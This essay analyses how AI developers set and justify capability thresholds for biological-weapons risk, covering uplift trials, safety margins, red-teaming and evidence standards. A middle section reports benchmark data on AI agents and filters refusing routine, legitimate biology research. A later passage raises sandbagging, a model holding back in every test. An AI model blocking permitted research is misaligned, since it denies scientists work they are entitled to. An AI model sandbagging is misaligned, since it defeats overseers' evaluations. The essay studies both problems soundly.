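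Steep curves are plausible because dangerous projects have many stages. Suppose a project has ten stages that must all succeed, and a model's help gives a novice a chance at each stage equal to the model's test score. At a score of 60 per cent, the chance of completing the project is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. At 80 per cent it is about 11 per cent, and at 90 per cent about 35 per cent. Raising the score from 60 to 80 per cent therefore makes completion nearly eighteen times as likely. The curve could even have an outright step if almost every novice fails at one stage until a model becomes good enough to help with it.

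Capabilities might also rise abruptly as models grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models. An abrupt rise between two tests could take a model past the whole margin. In its review of the first year, Anthropic judged that its imprecise buffer posed little risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Smooth improvement makes the next model's score easier to predict, but it doesn't make the relation between score and harm any less uncertain. That uncertainty matters most where a developer relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, as METR found that xAI and the coding company Magic did in their policies.

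Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and describe scales of this kind as "typically unvalidated", meaning that nobody knows how the scores relate to real outcomes. For example, if a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, the harm that users meet has not necessarily halved. Only 79 of the benchmarks, or 38 per cent, had definitions or proxies explicitly based on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Just 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The review did not count how many scales were unvalidated. Its counts are also only indirect evidence about tests of dangerous skills, because many of the benchmarks concern offensive output or attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

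Researchers can sometimes relate a test score to real use. Yu and colleagues took the share of harmful requests that Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, did not refuse and multiplied it by how often such requests appear in a collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. They estimated that it would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a hateful or toxic one about once in 15,000, roughly a sixfold difference despite the similar refusal rates.

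The same correction casts doubt on their suggestion that a benchmark's failure rate can serve as a lower bound on risk in use. The benchmark's failure rate for self-harm was 2.2 per cent, about 2,000 times the estimated rate per query. A benchmark can err in either direction, and a developer who adds a margin has to know which. The correction was possible because people make such requests often enough to be counted, whereas attempts to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help are too rare to support a similar correction.

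### The five-fold threshold for Claude Opus 4

The system card for Claude Opus 4 contains a margin based on people's performance instead of a model's quiz score. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. Uplift was the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. From its threat analysis, Anthropic estimated that uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk and 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable.

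The control group averaged 25 per cent, so the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant risk would require an average score of 125 per cent. If scores stop at 100 per cent, no model could reach that level, because even a perfect plan from every participant would give an uplift of four. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out this problem in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They acknowledged that the threshold could make sense if scores can exceed 100 per cent, but Anthropic had published neither the range of scores nor the grading rubric.

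Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more as an alternative threshold but did not define the term in its account of the trial. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, the group with the model would need to score 105 per cent, which is also unreachable. If it means a score of 80 per cent, the threshold is reachable but corresponds to an uplift of 3.2, well short of five.

A multiple makes better sense for a small probability. A model that raises a terrorist's chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent has multiplied it by five, and the chance could still rise much further. Anthropic may have had something like this in mind, since it describes the threshold for the written trial as "similar" to one for real-world scenarios. It kept a similar threshold to be conservative, even though it considered written trials much weaker proxies for those scenarios, which also involve hands-on skill and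 access to materials. But the same multiple can mean something quite different on a rubric. If the control group had scored 40 per cent on an easier rubric, perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 2.5, and every possible model would have fallen in the acceptable range.

The lower threshold, an uplift of 2.8, was at least within reach. With a baseline of 25 per cent, it corresponds to a score of 70 per cent. Participants with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an uplift of 2.53, and those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, an uplift of 1.70. Anthropic reports the control group's score as 25 per cent plus or minus 13. If the 13 points are a standard deviation, the average for a group of nine has a standard error of about four points. If the control group had averaged 21 per cent, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 3.0, above the threshold. Anthropic sensibly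 treated the actual result as too close to the threshold to rule the capability out. It also acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world.

### Why toxicologists can divide by ten

A margin is easier to interpret when it is in units of risk. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggests starting one of Anthropic's safety levels at a hundredth of the risk at which the next begins. If the higher level began at a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the lower would begin at one in a million. That margin is clear, but to apply it, a developer must convert test results into yearly risks, which requires the missing curve.

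Toxicologists have a better starting point. To set a safe daily intake of a chemical, they typically give animals a range of doses, find the highest that causes no observed harm, and divide it by 100. That allows a factor of ten for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another factor of ten for some people being more sensitive than most. If the highest dose with no observed harm in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

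Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration set out the hundredfold factor in 1954, largely as a rule of thumb. Later researchers compared how different species, and different people, absorb, break down and react to the same substances. Toxicologists can use these data to check how often a factor of ten is large enough, which it isn't for some chemicals, and to refine it. A World Health Organization programme splits the tenfold factor for species differences into a factor of 4 for how the body processes a chemical and a factor of 2.5 for how its tissues respond. Good measurements for a particular chemical can replace either number.

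This history offers some encouragement to people who want margins for AI tests, since toxicologists used their safety factors before checking them thoroughly. But even in 1954, they were dividing a dose they had given to living animals while watching for harm. An unvalidated AI test has no such measurement of harm behind it. AI evaluators also lack a large set of past cases with known test scores and known harm, so they cannot say how often a given margin would have been enough.

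The scale is another difficulty. A tenth of a dose is a definite amount because doses have a true zero and the same units for rats and people, but a tenth of a test score may mean nothing. On a quiz with four options per question, guessing earns 25 per cent. If a developer divided a danger mark of 80 per cent by ten, the new threshold would be 8 per cent, far below chance.

### When a rough margin is better than none

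Supporters of margins can reply that a developer has to choose some score at which to act, and that a cautious guess is better than an incautious one. The two invented curves are consistent with this, because a developer that acts at 60 per cent would catch every dangerous model it would have caught by acting at 80.

A safety margin can greatly reduce risk even when nobody knows how danger rises with the score. Suppose that models become dangerous at a single score, and that the evaluators consider every score between 40 and 100 per cent equally likely to be that point. If they require safeguards only from 80 per cent, there is a two-in-three chance that the danger point is lower, in which case they could clear a dangerous model. The chance falls to one in three if they act at 60 per cent, and to one in six if they act at 50. A lower threshold also puts safeguards on more harmless models,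 which is worthwhile when the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm.

This reasoning requires that danger does not fall as scores rise, and that the evaluators have some reason to think the lowest scores are safe. Experience with earlier models can provide that reason. If a model has been widely used without its safeguards and has caused no known harm, a new model with the same score is probably no worse, provided the test measures what matters. Anthropic used a weaker comparison for questions on creative biology, where it had no clear pass mark. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, against 0.41 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic took this as weak evidence against a large increase in capability. It declined to rely on the comparison more heavily because a series of small increases could cross an important threshold unnoticed. A developer can reduce that risk by comparing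 each new model with one fixed early model instead of its immediate predecessor.

The margin must also be wider than the usual jump in score from one tested model to the next, and the developer must act when a model reaches the mark. Even then, the margin helps only if test scores are related to the harm. In the earlier calculation with v, a low score on an unrelated test left the chance of a dangerous capability at 20 per cent. A stricter pass mark on such a test would flag more models, but they would be no more likely to be dangerous than the models that passed.

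## Treating a capability as present when it cannot be ruled out

A safety margin still relies on the test, because the developer acts only when the score reaches a threshold. A developer with deeper doubts about the test can instead presume that the model is capable of the harm until someone shows that it isn't. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer adds the safeguards that a capable model would need. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes a related idea, the precautionary principle.

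Supporters of this presumption argue that wrongly assuming a capability is present is a much less serious mistake than wrongly assuming it is absent. Needless safeguards cost money and frustrate some users, but a model without necessary safeguards could help someone start an epidemic. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) places AI-assisted biological attacks among low-probability, high-impact scenarios, and notes that a virus could spread far beyond its first target. It also seems fair for the developer to bear the burden when tests are too weak to give an answer, because the developer chooses the tests, decides how much to spend on them and profits from the release.

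With this presumption, the safety case also rests on a claim that is easier to test. A developer that assumes its model could help make a weapon must show that its safeguards would prevent this. Red-teamers can test those safeguards directly by trying to get forbidden answers, and they can tell whether they succeeded without making a virus.

### What Anthropic could not rule out for Claude Opus 4

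Anthropic wrote this presumption into its policy, which it says required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold and any model that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had this capability, but it had clearly ruled it out for every earlier model.

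The evidence was mixed. The planning trial's result was too close to Anthropic's limit to rule the capability out. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one long virology task, above the rule-in mark, and 72 per cent on the other, below it. Biosecurity staff at Deloitte saw substantially greater risk in some parts of the path to a weapon. But Anthropic also reported that the model kept making critical errors that would have stopped many attackers, and that every participant in the planning trial produced a plan with critical failures.

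The tests were only part of the reason for the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to apply these protections to its next leading model even if it had not established a need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them. The main safeguard against misuse was a set of separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways round these filters, and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. It called the step provisional and said it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

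Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time but ruled out the capability for that model, partly because of test scores, despite its middling results on the long virology tasks. Anthropic therefore presumed the capability only once scores had become worrying. A stricter version would also require developers to presume the capability when a model scored low on a test that nobody had validated.

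### Similar decisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several seemingly minor improvements could together push a model over it.

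The test results behind the decision were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions. On open-ended questions about faulty protocols, it beat earlier models but scored below the median expert, who got 42 per cent. It answered four of ten very hard biology questions from SecureBio that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts found that it could greatly speed up people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who acknowledged that nobody could be sure whether the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the safeguards. OpenAI gave the same justification when it treated a version of GPT-5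 as High.

In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model's knowledge of some weapons scenarios was enough to reach the company's early alert threshold. The company said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the main threshold, and it added safeguards in the meantime. It still accepted low scores on multiple-choice tests as some evidence that a model lacks the capability, because the information tested is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm.

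xAI acted that month for a different reason. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 60 to 71 per cent on the text-only questions of SecureBio's virology test, depending on the version, far above the experts' average. xAI added filters for biological and chemical weapons because of the model's strong performance, and did not argue from an inability to rule something out. It warned that a high score did not necessarily mean increased risk.

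The developers were less cautious outside biology. OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent below its High threshold for hacking because the system did about as well as o3 on capture-the-flag challenges and similar tests, although it acknowledged that such results were probably lower bounds on the system's ability. xAI did not test Grok 4 for radiological or nuclear capabilities. It expected little danger because governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials. That argument is sensible, but a strict presumption of capability would have required safeguards for any capability that the developer had not tested.

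### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers for Epoch AI in June 2025, shortly after the release of Opus 4. Four of the eight, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing to show whether they had run such tests. Among the others, benchmarks, which Ho and Berg define as automatically graded question sets, made up four of the ten biology tests for Anthropic's Opus 4, two of the four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of the five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

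Most of the publicly described benchmarks were approaching saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. Models mostly scored below human experts on these benchmarks in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later. Of the three benchmarks developers used most, only SecureBio's virology test still left much room for improvement, with a best score of 43.8 per cent. Anthropic had called that test saturated too, because its models had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since a model can beat the experts and still score far below the maximum.

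Ho and Berg were unsure what saturation of the tests implied about biological weapons, partly because an attacker could look up the correct versions of the protocols that ProtocolQA alters. The remaining tests were hard to interpret because developers disclosed so little about them. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

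Even so, they judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the safeguards. The evidence of danger was weak mainly because the tests could show so little either way, and their results did make the danger plausible. Such evidence can't support a claim that the model is safe. If Anthropic had run a demanding laboratory trial and found nothing, the evidence of danger would also have been weak, but there would have been much less reason to add the safeguards.

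### How much doubt justifies a safeguard

Read literally, a rule to add safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a capability would apply to every model, since no test reduces the chance of a capability to zero. A usable rule needs a line. Let p be the chance that the model has the capability, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the loss they would prevent if the model has it. L takes account of how likely attackers are to try and how often the safeguards would stop them. The safeguards are worth adding when the expected loss they prevent is greater than their cost:

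pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

If safeguards cost one fiftieth of the loss they would prevent, they are worth adding when the chance of the capability is above 2 per cent. In the earlier invented example, a low score left a 1.3 per cent chance of the capability if the test certainly tracked the harm, and a 2.6 per cent chance if there was a one-in-ten doubt that it did. A developer could therefore go without the safeguards in the first case but would have to add them in the second.

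Suppose that 1,000 models each have a 2.6 per cent chance of being capable, and that safeguards cost 1 unit per model and prevent a loss of 50 units for each capable one. Safeguards for all of them cost 1,000 units. About 26 models are capable, so the safeguards prevent a loss of about 1,300 units. If the chance is 1.3 per cent, about 13 are capable and the safeguards prevent a loss of about 650 units, which is less than they cost. Even at 2.6 per cent, about 974 models don't need the safeguards. A developer following this rule should therefore expect its presumption to be wrong most of the time, and later finding that a particular model was harmless would not show that the decision was a mistake.

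With these numbers, the developer can rely on a low score only if it is at least 94 per cent sure that the test tracks the harm. Under the presumption, doubt about a proxy therefore counts against the developer. Comparing the test with a realistic outcome could raise that confidence, so the developer has a reason to pay for a comparison when safeguards are expensive.

C and L are mostly guesses. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff debate the size of the biological risk, and even whether they can meaningfully estimate it. If the loss is ten times larger, the line falls to 0.2 per cent, and the developer would need safeguards despite a low score on the invented test, even if the link were certain. If the safeguards stop only half as much harm, the line rises to 4 per cent, and a low score on the doubtful test would be enough to go without them. The rule would not require filters on every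 small model. A model that starts with a 1 per cent chance of being capable, instead of 20 per cent, has about a 0.1 per cent chance after a low score with the one-in-ten doubt, which is below even the 0.2 per cent line.

### The cost to ordinary biology

Filters against biological weapons also block people who study toxins and viruses for good reasons. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents refuse such work. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks, of which 61 were routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 were fictional requests that resembled research but concealed a hazard. One routine task was to come up with small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, a step towards an antivenom. One hazardous task was to explain how to produce an unnamed protein, and an agent had to inspect the attached sequence to discover that the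 protein was toxic.

The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and ran every task three times on each. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both sets.

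Combinations that refused more routine work also refused more hazardous work, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the safeguards react mainly to the wording of a request. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the task before the model had reasoned about it. For GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 per cent. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers, describing his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

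In the decision rule, refusals of legitimate work raise C and missed hazards lower L, so both raise the chance of danger at which safeguards become worthwhile. But the benchmark does not show by how much. The experts chose routine tasks with language that might trigger a filter, so refusal rates on them are probably much higher than for biology as a whole. Wintermute and colleagues also say that a perfect agent might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks because they have possible harmful uses. They did not measure how much research the refusals prevented, or how many of those refusals would have happened without the 2025 decisions. Because the hazardous tasks were disguised, a low refusal rate on them does not mean that a model would answer an open request for help with a weapon.

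Developers can keep the presumption and still reduce how much legitimate work it blocks. Anthropic planned to exempt vetted organisations from some of its filters while continuing to monitor how they used the model. Better filters may also refuse fewer legitimate requests and catch more hazardous ones. LatchBio later found that xAI's Grok 4.6 was the only model it tested that refused more than half of the hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones. That is progress, but a model could meet both thresholds and still refuse nearly half of a biologist's routine requests.

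### A threshold that no longer separates models

Outsiders learn less from a developer's announcement that a model has crossed a capability threshold if the developer announces a crossing whenever it is unsure. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High, although AI Lab Watch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, judged that it performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. If a developer then presumes the capability for every later model, outsiders can't use the label to tell a system that might help a novice from one that certainly would.

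The presumption can also weaken a developer's incentive to find out whether the capability is real. A developer that has already installed filters gains little by paying for a long laboratory trial, because finding the capability would only confirm what it has assumed. A trial that did not find it might let the developer remove the filters, but if they are cheap, the saving would hardly justify the cost of the trial. However, Anthropic continued to study the question after May 2025 and helped to pay for a larger laboratory study, so this incentive is not the only influence on what developers do.

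Defenders can answer that a threshold exists to trigger safeguards, and that it does so even if it describes the model poorly. Waiting for certainty also leaves a developer exposed to the gradual build-up that worried OpenAI. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification without definitive evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model does extremely well on every test for a property, the developer should either presume the model has it or accept that better tests were needed. A developer can preserve most of the lost information by publishing its estimate of the capability separately from its decision about safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI did part of this in 2025 by saying plainly that they had not established the capability.

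### Presuming only where safeguards are cheap

Critics may also suspect that developers adopt the presumption only when they have the safeguards ready. In the 2025 cases, developers that presumed the capability added filters and monitoring but still released their models. Google DeepMind's security already met the level that its framework recommends for the main biology threshold, so presuming the capability required no new security. Anthropic had been preparing its safeguards since the previous model. Eight days before activating them, it amended its security standard, widening an exclusion for highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders to cover sophisticated insiders. Although Anthropic called the change minor, the change made the standard easier to meet just before the standard applied.

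The next threshold up is a harder case, because it requires more demanding safeguards and a developer without them might have to withhold the model. Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the relevant threshold or had the required safeguards. For weapons, the next threshold was the ability to substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Anthropic said it could confidently rule this out for Opus 4, although it described its work on the relevant threats as preliminary. The model did not consistently complete computational biology tasks, and expert red-teamers thought it unlikely to give other experts substantial help. The conclusion may well have been right, but Anthropic based it on poor performance on proxies, the kind of argument it had stopped using for the lower threshold.

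The decision rule gives developers a partial defence, because under it they should presume a capability more readily when the safeguards are cheap. If withholding a model costs 20 times as much as adding filters and would prevent the same loss, the threshold for presuming the capability rises from 2 to 40 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance of the capability, a developer could then reasonably add filters but not withhold the model. The defence weakens if the higher capability is also more destructive. If the loss is 20 times greater as well, the threshold returns to 2 per cent, and the developer should presume the higher capability as readily as the lower one.

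Anthropic has applied the presumption at one higher threshold, which concerns models able to automate some of its own research. It promised a report on sabotage (harm caused largely by a model's own actions) for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without first establishing that the model had the capability. Anthropic said it did this to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what each model could do. Applying the presumption meant that Anthropic had to argue that the risk was low. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and Anthropic released the model.

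Competition makes the presumption harder to sustain when following it would mean withholding a model. L includes only the loss that this developer's safeguards prevent. If a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers can use that one, so withholding a model prevents less harm, but the developer gives up just as much. In version 3.0 of the policy, from 2026, Anthropic recommends capability thresholds and heightened safeguards for the whole industry. If every developer had to follow the same presumption, attackers would have fewer alternatives, and each developer's safeguards would prevent more harm.

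## Requiring red-teaming or human trials before the score counts

A developer that assumes its model has a capability can add safeguards without learning whether it does. A reviewer might instead want the developer to find out. The reviewer could then accept a low score on an unvalidated proxy as support for a claim that the model lacks the capability, but only alongside a different and more realistic kind of evidence, such as experts probing the model or novices attempting laboratory work with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues take a similar position. They call benchmarks and red-teaming essential, but also want developers to measure how much a model adds to what a person could do with ordinary tools.

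The best argument for the requirement is that adding more quizzes can't remove a flaw they all share, as the earlier calculation showed. That flaw may be that written knowledge has little to do with laboratory success. A laboratory experiment wouldn't have this flaw, because it tests that success directly.

### What red teams, trials and outsiders each add

Expert red-teaming tests a model in a real conversation rather than on a fixed set of questions. A virologist who gets a vague answer can ask again, supply a missing detail or describe a failed experiment, as an attacker would, and may find useful help that no quiz question covers. Red-teaming is therefore also a check on elicitation. It mainly requires time from experts, who are scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues object that most exercises stop once harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it. Reports also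 rarely include a baseline showing what the same person could have done with a search engine.

An uplift trial goes a step further and tests what people can do with what the model writes. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Without the model-alone condition, researchers can't tell whether participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. A laboratory trial can also reveal problems that no written test would. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the interaction between people, AI and equipment as a likely point of failure. Such trials are laborious because researchers must watch the participants throughout, partly for safety. They are also slow, since ethical review, experiments and analysis can take weeks to months.

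Outside evaluation deals with the developer's conflict of interest. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders bring different methods and can expose blind spots and badly chosen thresholds, so that fewer dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. Outside evaluation also takes staff time, may delay release and creates a security risk, because an evaluator with access to a model without safeguards could misuse it or take know-how to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with precautions that other industries already use. But outside evaluation doesn't protect against a flawed test if the outside team only reruns the developer's version.

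None of these methods covers the final steps of obtaining a dangerous pathogen and turning it into a weapon.

### When a second line of evidence helps

Safety engineers have long combined separate lines of evidence, which they call the legs of an argument. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs to support a claim about how often its protection software would fail. One leg was evidence about the quality of the design process, and the other was a direct examination of the finished system.

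Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculate how much confidence a second leg adds. In their example, each leg rests on an assumption with a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the assumption is true, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the safety claim is wrong. If the assumption is false, they cautiously treat the claim as wrong. One leg therefore leaves a doubt of 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19, or 81 per cent confidence. With two legs, the argument fails only if both assumptions are false. If the chance of that is r, the doubt is r + 0.1(1 − r).

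| Chance that both assumptions are false (r) | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% (the value if they were independent) | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |

The second leg recovers nearly all the confidence lost to doubtful assumptions if its flaws are separate from the first leg's, but adds nothing if the two legs share all their flaws. Confidence can't go above 90 per cent here because Bloomfield and Littlewood don't raise it further when two sound legs agree.

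The earlier AI example works in much the same way. The developer began with a 20 per cent chance that the model was capable, and a low score on a test with an even chance of tracking the harm cut this to 8.7 per cent. Suppose a second test, with the same even chance of tracking the harm and the same error rates, also gives a low score. If the two tests' links to harm hold or fail independently, a capable model gets two low scores with probability 0.275², or about 0.076, and an incapable one with probability 0.725², or about 0.526. The chance that the model is capable then falls to 3.5 per cent. If instead a single flaw would break both links and make the two results agree, those probabilities are about 0.251 and 0.701, and the chance falls only to 8.2 per cent.

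Different methods can easily share a flaw. A quiz and a written planning exercise both measure what people or models can put on paper. If the developer has failed to bring out the model's full ability, a quiz, a red team and a laboratory trial that use the same version will all understate the danger. Sandbagging is another possible shared flaw. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model that held back in every test would limit what any number of sources could reveal together.

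Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the legs of a safety argument are ever fully independent. If one leg's assumption turns out to be false, that suggests the team misunderstands the system in general, which makes the other leg's assumption less credible too. They cite a study that found physicists overstated the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, even though colleagues around the world checked the work.

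Adding a second leg to a safety argument can lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a two-legged argument for a safety system, combining test runs with a formal check that the software matched its specification. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 12 per cent and the two together left 4.5 per cent. In another, 10,006 test runs without a failure gave 99.96 per cent confidence, and adding a successful formal check reduced it to 96.7 per cent. Their model assumes that software always passes the check if the specification is wrong, and that faulty software almost never passes if the specification is correct. The pass therefore raised the chance of a wrong specification from about 0.04 to 3.7 per cent, and a wrong specification made an unreliable system more likely. Littlewood and Wright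 concede that real experts might not hold beliefs like those in the second example.

Something similar could happen with an AI model. If a red team can't get even textbook-level help from an otherwise strong model, a reviewer should suspect that the set-up is faulty or the model is holding back, and should also trust its low quiz scores less.

### Red teams and trials are proxies too

The main objection to requiring red-teaming or human trials is that they haven't been checked against real harm either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that researchers can't recruit terrorists for trials and so must guess which of their traits matter. Practical constraints may lead developers to use their own employees, or only people with security clearance. Employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers. If so, they might do well without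 the model, and the trial would understate how much the model helps a less skilled person.

A determined attacker could also keep trying for months, but participants in Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 had up to two days. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside evaluators often can only send a model requests and read its answers, without being able to examine its internal workings.

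Samples are also small. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public studies of uplift on harmful tasks but give a sample size for only five. Those samples range from 15 teams to 100 people, and one of the five studies had eight people in each group. Suppose a model enables one novice in ten to complete a task that none could complete alone. In a group of ten, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that nobody succeeds and the model looks harmless. Researchers would need 29 people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. If the model enables only one novice in a hundred, they would need 299.

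A finding of "no significant difference" in such a small trial is therefore poor evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. To support a safety claim, researchers would also have to show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand. They would register their plans before collecting data, ideally with a government AI institute. Anthropic did set thresholds for its Opus 4 trial, whatever their faults. Red-teaming often has no pass mark, and a developer can describe almost any report as reassuring if it hasn't decided which findings would count as dangerous.

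Kaur shows how little a clean red-team result may be worth. It counts as evidence only if the red team would probably have found something in a dangerous model and probably nothing in a safe one. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team reports dangerous help from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A clean result then divides the odds of danger by nine, reducing an initial 20 per cent chance to 2.7 per cent. If the team instead reports dangerous help from 85 per cent of safe models, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5 and leaves a 14 per cent chance. Developers usually report only how often attacks succeed, which doesn't distinguish these two cases. They could estimate both reporting rates by giving a red team several models, some of them secretly trained in a harmless but obscure skill.

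Despite these serious weaknesses, realistic methods avoid assumptions that a quiz requires. A laboratory trial measures how novices do with a model's help, so it doesn't have to assume that a model with poor written knowledge can't help them. Its participants and tasks must still be realistic.

How much better evidence helps depends on which premise it makes unnecessary. In the earlier example, an argument with three premises, each 90 per cent likely to be true, left a 4.9 per cent chance that a low-scoring model was capable. Removing the need for one premise would lower that only to 3.8 per cent. But if that premise had only a 50 per cent chance of being true, removing it would lower the figure from 10.4 to 3.8 per cent. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that bears on the weakest premise. If the doubt is about hands-on skill, more red-teaming in a chat window will not resolve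 it.

### Checking a proxy on harmless tasks

Developers release models faster than researchers can run large trials. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks, or when the prediction crossed a threshold. This would work only if the benchmarks track uplift, so the paper also proposes testing proxies on harmless tasks similar to the dangerous one.

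An appendix sketches a method for predicting whether a proxy task is valid. Experts would rate every task on 18 features, including the expertise and tools it needs and how easily others could detect it. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and check whether tasks with similar ratings also show similar uplift. In the paper's example, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target is a plan for acquiring materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. Their similarity score is 0.78, which gives a predicted 88 per cent chance that the proxy is valid.

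Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the numbers behind that prediction for illustration, and those numbers make the method look better at separating valid proxies from invalid ones than it is. The same formula gives a proxy with a similarity of zero a 68 per cent chance of being valid. The standard for validity is also low, since the appendix requires a correlation of only 0.25. That corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation, whereas the main text gives 25 per cent.

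A harder problem is that harmless tasks differ from dangerous ones in the ways that make the dangerous ones dangerous. In the worked example, the two tasks are rated similarly for expertise and tools but very differently for detectability, reversibility and potential scale. An attacker who must avoid detection can't ask a supplier or a colleague for help, so a proxy that predicts success at open, legal work might not predict success at secret work. Still, if a test failed to predict performance even on similar harmless tasks, there would be little reason to trust it on the dangerous one, and developers could check this without putting anyone at risk.

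### Stand-in measures in medicine

Drug researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They often can't wait to see whether patients live longer, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test, that should predict the outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a surrogate for ordinary approval if good evidence shows that it predicts how a treatment affects patients, as it does with LDL cholesterol for heart disease.

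For serious conditions, the FDA can also grant accelerated approval on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", but the company must then run a confirmatory trial. Even this lower standard requires more than face validity. AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* quotes a definition that calls for a strong rationale based on biological mechanism, population data or both.

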